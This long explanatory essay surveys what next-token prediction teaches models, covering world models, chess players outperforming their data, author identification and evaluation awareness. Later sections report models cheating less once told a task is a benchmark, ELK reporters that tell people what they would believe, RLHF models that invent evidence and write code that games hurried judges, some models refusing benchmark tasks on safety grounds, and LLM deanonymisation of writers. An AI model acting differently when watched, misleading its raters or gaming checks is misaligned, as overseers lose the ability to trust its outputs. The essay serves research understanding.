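Good predictions can come from a poor model of the world. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of an internal model.

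Researchers trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each example contained an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as N or SW. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activity 91 percent of the time.

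Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both routes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10, and a model trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's own error rate, was much closer to the real one.

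Detours also exposed a weakness. At random points along each trip, the researchers replaced the model's predicted turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. When they replaced 10 percent of turns, the shortest-route model produced a valid route only 6 percent of the time, while the random-walk model always did. With 75 percent of turns replaced, the success rates were 0 and 51 percent.

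They concluded that none of the models had recovered the street map, but later work points to a different conclusion for the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internal activity and found an accurate representation of nearly every intersection and most of the streets between them. They also edited the taxi's apparent position to put it next to its destination. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the model then chose the turn that would lead to the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

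Beckmann and colleagues attribute the model's errors mainly to losing track of its location. In training, it was usually about nine moves from its destination, but in the test that produced the strange map, the median trip was 32 moves. The signal for the current intersection weakened far from the destination and late in a trip, and signals for other intersections could overwhelm it. The model then chose a turn that would have been legal at another intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips completed despite detours rose from 63 to 72 percent, and the score for pairs of routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Neither result was close to perfect, so the model may have other problems too.

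The models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, by contrast, really did seem to have poor maps. Two models with the same architecture, each with 1.5 billion parameters, differed enormously:

| Test | Trained on nearly shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually worked | 16.9% | 94.0% |
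| Street connections recovered by a probe | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Trips completed despite detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both models had the same objective, but the random-walk model had nearly three times as much training data, and its data were far more varied. The objective can matter too. A probe could recover 82 percent of street connections from smaller random-walk models, and 95 percent when those models were also trained to predict the next internal state.

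### What the training data require a model to tell apart

The taxi results make sense if a model learns to distinguish two situations only when confusing them would worsen its predictions. A shortest route never turns away from its destination to go around the block, so a model can predict such routes well without learning where those turns lead. Random walks take every kind of turn, so a model that confuses two intersections will eventually give low probability to a turn the taxi takes.

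Othello models show a similar contrast. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 140,000 games by human players. Its top prediction was illegal 5 percent of the time, and the best probe was wrong on 9.4 percent of squares. Vafa and colleagues found that this model usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board, and that it failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves. The model trained on random games did well on both tests.

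Karvonen suspected that the problem was too few games, since his chess model learned the board from about 120 times as many human games. The taxi experiments suggest that quantity isn't enough, because the model trained on nearly shortest routes had 31 million of them. The positions in human chess games may be more varied than the turns in routes generated by shortest-route software.

A model can also learn some distinctions better than others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) assigned Othello boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned models on 100 examples. They then checked whether the models gave the same label to other games that reached the same board. The models confused different boards more often when those boards allowed the same next moves. Models fine-tuned to draw the board often drew it incorrectly, but the board they drew still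 allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

Beckmann and colleagues found the same tendency in the random-walk taxi model, which represents intersections similarly if they have the same legal turns. A smaller model, which they followed through training, learned which turns were legal before it learned to tell individual intersections apart. They think grouping intersections by legal turns makes the model more reliable, since confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if both allow the same turns.

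The Othello labels don't contradict the probes that found an accurate board. A probe trained on a very large number of positions can learn where to find the information, while 100 examples show what a model uses most readily when it has to guess. Training on Othello still helped with new tasks. A transformer trained on Othello learned to judge which color had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one that learned the task without prior training.

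### Predicting orbits without gravity

For their best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error). They then fine-tuned it to state the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers.

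Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that best fit the model's answers was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses, which doesn't include distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. A simple method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the test was fair in that respect.

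Vafa and colleagues allowed for the possible objection that predicting orbits could never reveal a light planet's mass, because its path doesn't depend on that mass. They gave the model two true force values from each solar system in the test. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it too gave a nonsensical law.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the data represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring intervals were no more related than any other two, and the model only partly learned which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues instead represented positions as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors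 would not build up.

What the new models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the shape of the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

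The model that could use more positions also made better predictions, since fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. The objective therefore favored Kepler's description of orbits over Newton's explanation. As argued earlier, the best predictor of Brahe's journal needs something like a correct account of how planets move. But that account can predict well and still leave out gravity, which would be needed for other problems, such as working out what happens when a comet passes close to Jupiter. Liu and colleagues simulated only a single planet around a fixed sun. They also used probes but no interventions, so they have not shown that their models calculate with the quantities they probed for.

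Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most advanced language models in 2025. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values measured, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law, so they had failed to recognize that it applied. The test was small and newer models are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

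### When the right answer is an unlikely one

Next-token training also teaches a model which strings of words are common, and this can interfere with tasks where how common they are shouldn't matter. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a random list of words.

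In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued that because language models are trained to predict the next word, they should be expected to do worse when the right answer is an improbable string. Suppose a model is decoding a cipher, and the evidence from the ciphertext favors a rare word over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common word is 100 times more likely in that sentence. A good predictor of ordinary text should then prefer the common word by 10 to 1. This is sensible if most hidden messages are ordinary sentences, but it produces errors when someone wants an exact decoding. McCoy and colleagues add that this view also makes the models' successes more impressive, since it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode ciphers at all.

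In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It often did better than earlier models, especially at swapping certain words in a text with the words before them. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. Later models may have narrowed the gap, and an agent that can run code can avoid it by writing a short program to decode the message.

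## Predictors that outperform the people they learned from

A preference for probable answers can make a model better at chess than any of the players it learned from, although it makes a model worse at decoding ciphers. The chess model can surpass those players without being rewarded for winning, as long as it predicts their moves well and chooses its own slightly differently than they do.

### When mistakes cancel out

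Suppose 60 percent of the players who reach a certain chess position find the best move, and the rest split evenly among four bad ones. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the best move a probability of 60 percent and each bad move 10 percent. If the model samples its moves at random according to these probabilities, it finds the best move 60 percent of the time, as the players do. If it always takes the most probable move, it finds the best move every time.

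A setting called temperature covers everything in between. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it squares them, so the best move's 0.6 becomes 0.36 and each bad move's 0.1 becomes 0.01. After rescaling, the best move's probability is 0.36 out of 0.40, or 90 percent.

Lowering the temperature backfires when most players make the same mistake. In the last column of this table, 60 percent of players fall into one trap and only 40 percent find the best move:

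| Temperature | Best move found if mistakes scatter | Best move found if players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A model's most probable answer can be right even when most of the answers it learned from were wrong, as long as no single wrong answer was more common than the right one. Suppose one player makes the best move 40 percent of the time and mistake X the other 60 percent, while a second player makes the best move 40 percent of the time and mistake Y the other 60 percent. Each player's most common move is a mistake, but a model trained equally on both gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and each mistake 30 percent, so its most probable move is the best one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text by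 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20 percent of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. At a temperature of zero, the model got more than 80 percent of the facts right.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on human chess games from Lichess. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The input was each game's moves as a string of characters, without the board or the players' ratings. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength.

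At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. With the lower temperature, the 1000 model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. By Stockfish's estimate, its chance of winning rose by an average of only 2 percentage points per position, but by much more in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

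Zhang and colleagues also prove that plain sampling cannot produce this result if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in every situation. The model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

The model capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, moves varied less in the games with higher caps, at least in positions that occurred often enough to compare. Another possible explanation is that networks this small, playing without a view of the board, cannot get much beyond 1500. The researchers add that a model's ability to cancel out human errors is not evidence that it could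 devise solutions beyond human experts.

### Mistakes that players share

How far this method can go depends on how many mistakes people have in common. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured this indirectly with Maia, a set of nine networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900.

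Maia plays the move it assigns the highest probability, so each version should be stronger than the players whose games it was trained on. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia 1100's Lichess profile has shown a rapid rating of 1510, about 400 points above the players it learned from.

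The committee still blunders often, because some blunders are common. When a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Each version of Maia best predicted players near its own level, although CSSLab (2020), which developed Maia, had thought that weak players might simply mix good moves with random blunders, which no model could predict. Players at a given level must therefore share some habits, including bad ones, and lowering the temperature reinforces those habits.

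Maia also shows that predicting players and beating them require different skills. Stockfish plays far better than any 1100-rated human, but the versions that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested matched at most about 41 percent of human moves, compared with almost 53 percent for the best Maia. When they let Maia look ahead, as strong chess programs do, its predictions became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

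Later models have improved only gradually. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their newest model, Maia-3, matched 57.1 percent of moves on a different set of games. On the same games, GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7 percent, more than the specialized Maia-2's 52.0 percent, although GPT-3.5 could also see the earlier moves. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the same person may choose different moves when shown a position twice.

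### Knowledge that no single author had

A model can also outperform the people it learned from because different people know different things. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 10 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each would score 50 percent. If each writes only about their own field, a model that imitates them perfectly would score 90 percent, even with plain sampling. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply because the doctor and the lawyer are not equally likely to have written about any given question.

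Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about what they didn't know.

Combining two people's knowledge in a single answer was harder. One expert might know who composed an anthem and another where that composer was born, so neither can say where the anthem's composer was born. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a method that used only simple statistical shortcuts. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, such as the composer's name, it got more than 60 percent right. The model had also trained on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know, and it did worse when trained on fewer of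 them.

Scientific papers offer a more realistic test, because no scientist can read everything relevant to a new experiment. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. Experts had to pick the real one. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity. The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent correct, and the 171 experts averaged 63.4 percent. The human score rose to 66.2 percent when counting only answers from the fifth of experts who rated their own knowledge of the topic highest.

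The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have used the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. Items that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others (an average correlation of 0.75), but difficulty for the models was only weakly correlated with difficulty for the experts (0.15). Base models did better than versions trained for conversation.

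However, choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than predicting a result. The scientists wrote the background sentences after they knew the result, so their choice of what to mention may reveal it. A model could notice that an altered result doesn't fit the rest of the abstract without being able to predict what the experiment would show.

Newer tests remove this help. *SciPredict* (2026) found that some models were slightly more accurate than human experts at predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, though not accurate enough to guide research on their own. The experts were much better at knowing which results they could predict. They were right about 80 percent of the time on questions they considered predictable, and 5 percent of the time on those they thought would require an experiment. The models couldn't reliably tell these cases apart. In the neuroscience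 test, by contrast, models were right more often when the two versions differed more in perplexity.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) hides the outcomes of laboratory experiments until the model has committed to a prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly on tasks in chemistry, biology and medicine, so their results are weaker evidence of what they can predict. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. A researcher who can do this well needs fewer experiments, so the ability would speed up AI research.

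### When the result comes before the moves

In April 2023, in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, titotal asked how well a very advanced language model would play chess if it had trained on every human game and no computer games. The commenter expected it to mainly model the psychology of someone like Magnus Carlsen, the best human player. That would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but titotal thought the model would still be learning to play human chess, and that Stockfish, the chess engine, would easily beat it.

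Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome first. If a model trains on game records that give the winner before the moves, a user can write that White wins and let the model continue as White. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level.

The shared mistake from earlier shows how this works. Suppose the 60 percent of players who fall into the trap go on to win 20 percent of their games, while the 40 percent who find the best move win 60 percent:

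| Move | Players who choose it | Games won after it | Share of all games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Best move | 40% | 60% | 67% |

A model conditioned on White winning should therefore give the best move a probability of 67 percent instead of 40. Choosing the most probable move then avoids the trap, which lowering the temperature alone could not do. But this works only for mistakes that greatly reduce the chance of winning. If players who fell into the trap still won half their games, the trap would account for 56 percent of wins and remain the most probable move.

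The winning chances in this calculation also come from games between humans, so a risky move that usually works against people can score well even if Stockfish would refute it at once. The user could ask for a win against Stockfish, but titotal's training data contain no such games, so the model would have to extrapolate. Shlomi's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect the model to play better than the average player in the data, but a weaker reason to expect superhuman play. titotal conceded that a future model might beat the best human this way, but maintained that it would still be matching patterns in human games.

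In the game records that Zhang and colleagues used, the result came after the moves, so the result can't explain their models' gains. They mention an earlier system, Decision Transformer, that learned from sequences labeled with how well they turned out. Users could ask it for a better outcome than any in the training data and sometimes get it.

### How far imitation limits behavior

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very good imitator of humans would stay within the range of human behavior. No human has gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor one. Training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from people, and they think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to explain in detail why training would fail to do this.

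One objection they consider is that a model might learn to "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve this goal as a human would", because the first is often a simpler description. They reply that a model capable of taking over the world should also be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, and its training data would be full of human plans. Another worry is that a model might continue a story about a superintelligence by acting it out. They reply similarly that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of that author would describe the takeover without containing a plan that works.

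This argument is strong for a model that samples from accurate predictions of what people would do. It concerns what the model does, so it is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that such a model may know far more than the people it imitates. But it doesn't cover every way of using the model. When Maia 1100 always plays the most probable move, it wins too often to be mistaken for the players it learned from. Asking for an unusually good outcome moves the model further from typical human behavior, and reinforcement learning replaces imitation with a different objective. These examples don't refute Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, because playing chess 400 points better is very far from taking over the world. But they show that it isn't safe to assume human performance is the upper limit when testing a model trained on human data.

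A model may also do much worse than it could because it is imitating weak players. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. The study selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. Linear probes detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with an average accuracy of about 96 percent, which hardly changed with the rating setting. The network still represented threats that its moves failed to address when it imitated a weak player.

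Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into moves and contains 8.2 percent of its parameters. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at rating settings below 1200 from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. Because the new layer was trained on the correct moves, it could have learned some chess itself. But most of the improvement remained when the researchers trained it only on activity from the highest rating setting and applied it to the lower ones. Maia-2 could already find the best move in all of these positions when imitating a strong player, so the retraining recovered an existing ability and did not take the model beyond its own best play.

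## Modelling the author and the judge

Maia-2 receives each player's rating as an input, but writers rarely state their age, nationality or profession at the top of a document. A model predicts their words better if it can infer these details, just as Karvonen's chess model benefited from estimating its players' skill. Next-token prediction therefore rewards the ability to work out who a writer is, even though someone who wants help with a cover letter hasn't asked the assistant to do that. Training can also reward a model for recognizing the setting a text comes from and, once people rate its answers, for predicting what those people will believe.

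### Inferring the writer

Suppose half of all texts come from writers who use the spelling "grey" in 20 percent of their texts, and half from writers who use it in 2 percent. In 1,000 texts from each group, "grey" appears in 200 from the first and 20 from the second. A text containing "grey" is therefore 10 times as likely to come from the first group as from the second, which gives the first group a probability of about 91 percent.

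Knowing this helps predict later words. Suppose the writer is about to use "organise" or "organize", and the first group uses the s spelling 80 percent of the time and the second group 5 percent. A predictor that ignores the clue should give the s spelling a probability of 42.5 percent. One that uses the clue should give it 73 percent, which lowers its average loss on that word by about 0.28 bits.

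Independent clues multiply the odds. If a million writers are equally likely to have written a text, and it contains six clues that are each ten times as common in one woman's writing as in everyone else's, she is about as likely to be the author as all the others combined. Real clues overlap, since someone who writes "grey" probably also writes "organise", so identifying her would take more of them, but a long text contains many. When a letter ends with a signature, the model also has to predict the writer's name.

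Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested what the models of the time could infer about people from their posts on Reddit, where most users are pseudonymous. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test used 520 profiles that people had labeled by hand with eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6 percent of the time. People can make such inferences too, but Staab and colleagues estimated that the models made them at 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time.

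In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify people by name rather than infer their attributes. They gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 users of the forum Hacker News had written, with names and links removed. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent) and named the wrong person for 25. All of these users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. The agent could also search the web, so the result doesn't show how much the model itself had learned about anyone.

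Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, removed the web search. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates or other writing samples. One collection was 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, did so for 49 percent.

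Most people are still hard to identify. On new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31 percent of the time. It was right for 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but for only 2 percent by people who hadn't posted there at all. Desai and colleagues also asked the models how familiar they were with each username, without showing them any text. The answers predicted accuracy well, as this table for Fable 5.2 shows:

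| How familiar the model said it was with the account | Accuracy with little reasoning | Accuracy with the most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of her writing, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other well-known writers.

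Much of this ability is knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 new papers on language technology and asked it to name two researchers who study the problem. It named an author of the paper 12 percent of the time, and 53 percent when it saw the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author of 76 percent of the papers. Style also matters, since Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments fell from 16.8 to 10.4 percent after another model rewrote them to disguise the writers' style.

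These results fit the idea that models learn about writers by predicting their text. Fable 5.2 more easily identified reviewers whose names appeared more often near the names of machine-learning conferences in a public training corpus. The correlation was modest (0.31), but stronger than the correlations with reviewers' numbers of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11). Opus 5.5 could also use its knowledge of writers to imitate them. Given only the username and the forum, it wrote comments in the style of Reddit accounts, then tried to identify the accounts from these imitations. It succeeded for 45 percent of the accounts that it had both called familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it had neither called familiar nor identified.

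However, Desai and colleagues tested only post-trained models. The gains from longer reasoning suggest that post-training also contributes, by helping a model use knowledge it would otherwise fail to recall. Testing base models on the same texts would show how much they can do without post-training.

### Recognizing a test

The setting of a text also helps predict what comes next. The next line probably begins with "A" after a multiple-choice question in an exam, but not after a question typed into a chat window. A model that can tell the two settings apart predicts text in both better. Since many tests of AI systems look like exams, next-token training could teach a model to recognize them without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

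In 2025, Needham and colleagues had leading models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that the models scored about 0.83, compared with an upper figure of about 0.92 for people. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5.

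Probes detect the same distinction inside models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent it even though nobody explicitly trained them to. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and reports that the signal grew with model size, following a power law.

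However, a probe may succeed merely because benchmark questions tend to have a standard layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* asks whether probes detect the evaluation or only this layout. The difference hardly matters for predicting text, because the layout is useful either way, but a model that recognizes only the layout would not detect a test that looks like ordinary work.

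*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on where the ability comes from, by comparing models at successive stages of training. Its probes could already separate evaluations from real conversations in base models. They did considerably better after supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example responses, and then leveled off. The internal representations also changed most at that step. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the later stages matched one another at 0.998 or above but matched the base model at only 0.72 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one.

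So the model seems to learn a first version of the distinction from prediction, which fine-tuning then sharpens. This is uncertain because the real conversations came from a collection of user chats and the evaluations came from benchmarks, and the two may differ in layout.

A model can also recognize a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 35 open models and found that the signal of this recognition was usually clearest before the midpoint of the network. Changing the signal affected the models' behavior only when researchers intervened strongly and in several layers.

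*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure how often recognizing a test affects what its models do. The company counted the test transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

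peralice (2026) measured such a change in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Two Claude models attempted a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

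Both models could read the sentence, so the difference between them lay in what they did with the information, not in their ability to spot a test. Post-training is the more likely cause, because that is when a model is rewarded for its own conduct, but we can't establish this from the comparison without knowing what else changed between the two versions.

To separate the two sources properly, researchers would need copies of one model from before, during and after post-training. They would also need prompts with matched layouts, including tests that read like casual messages and casual messages that read like tests. If the base model could still tell tests from casual messages, it must have learned the distinction from prediction. Removing the signal from each copy would show whether that copy's behavior depends on it. Researchers could also train two base models, one without any documents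 about AI testing, and give both the same post-training.

### Predicting what the judge will believe

Post-training often replaces next-token loss with people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model trains to produce answers that the second would rate highly. The first model could get the best score just by being right if the raters were always right, but when they are wrong, they give the highest rating to the answer they believe. To get the best possible score, the model therefore has to predict what the raters will believe, although the developers only wanted correct answers.

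*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system picks a series whose forecast looks good to people. Some forecasts look good only because somebody will have tampered with the camera. To forecast the false picture accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but the people watching the video can't see it.

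The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Training could produce an honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator. It finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the video:

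| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief fakes the picture, then takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples all resemble the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score, so the score doesn't favor the honest one. If a few examples from the third row are included and people label the diamond as safe, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake. Next-token prediction likewise rewards a model for predicting a writer's errors.

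Christiano and colleagues set labeling mistakes aside and ask whether an extra penalty could steer training toward the direct translator. One option is to penalize computation, with a weight λ like that of an auxiliary loss:

*total penalty = penalty for wrong answers + λ × computation used*

Neither reporter gives wrong answers in training, so a penalty on computation favors the one that uses less. A human simulator has to reason through a person's understanding of the world to answer even one question, while a direct translator may be able to look up something the predictor has already worked out. If simulating the person takes a million operations and translating takes 10,000, the penalty favors the honest translator.

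The counterexample is a much bigger predictor. If it represents the vault atom by atom, a translator may have to combine billions of values to determine whether the vault contains a diamond. Simulating the person could still take a million operations, because the person hasn't changed, and the same penalty would then favor the human simulator. Penalizing the reporter's complexity fails for a similar reason. A description of how a person thinks has a fixed length, but a dictionary that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones can grow with the predictor.

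Christiano and colleagues think penalizing computation is more promising than penalizing complexity. Some questions take people a great deal of reasoning, and a translator could save work on those by reusing what the predictor has already computed. But the training questions would have to include problems that take the simulator a lot of computation and the translator only a little. A question about an encrypted message might not help, because it could be too hard for both.

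Another proposal penalizes reporters for relying on information that the predictor computes late. A human simulator needs the finished video, whereas a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. It's then clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter can therefore answer early if it says the diamond is safe as soon as it can establish either that this is true or that people will think so. That answer will be wrong if the theft goes ahead.

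Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations and penalize inconsistencies, but a dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a related counterexample to several later proposals. In it, the reporter uses the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers depend on the predictor's internal activity without revealing what that activity represents.

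Each counterexample describes a predictor for which a training method would fail, but doesn't show that real training would produce such a predictor. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at about 50 percent. Their argument is a reason not to infer honesty from a good score, but it isn't an estimate of how often training would produce a human simulator.

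### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effects of using approval as the reward. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another of the same size wrote programs. They recruited people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, and paid them more for correct judgments. Judges had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program.

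RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three experiments, but the judges approved more of the answers and made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate before RLHF | Judges' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
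| Programming, reward for passing two simple checks | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The question-answering models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false answers. The programming reward imitated the judges, who usually tried only a few simple checks. After training, the model wrote more incorrect programs that passed the judges' checks. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

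A model could do all this without a human simulator. It could learn a few habits that work on most hurried readers, such as citing evidence confidently, without working out what a particular judge believes. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had almost perfectly detected bad behavior planted in another model, but it did no better than chance on their own models. These models may have had no internal signal that their answers were misleading, or they may have represented it differently from the model with the planted behavior.

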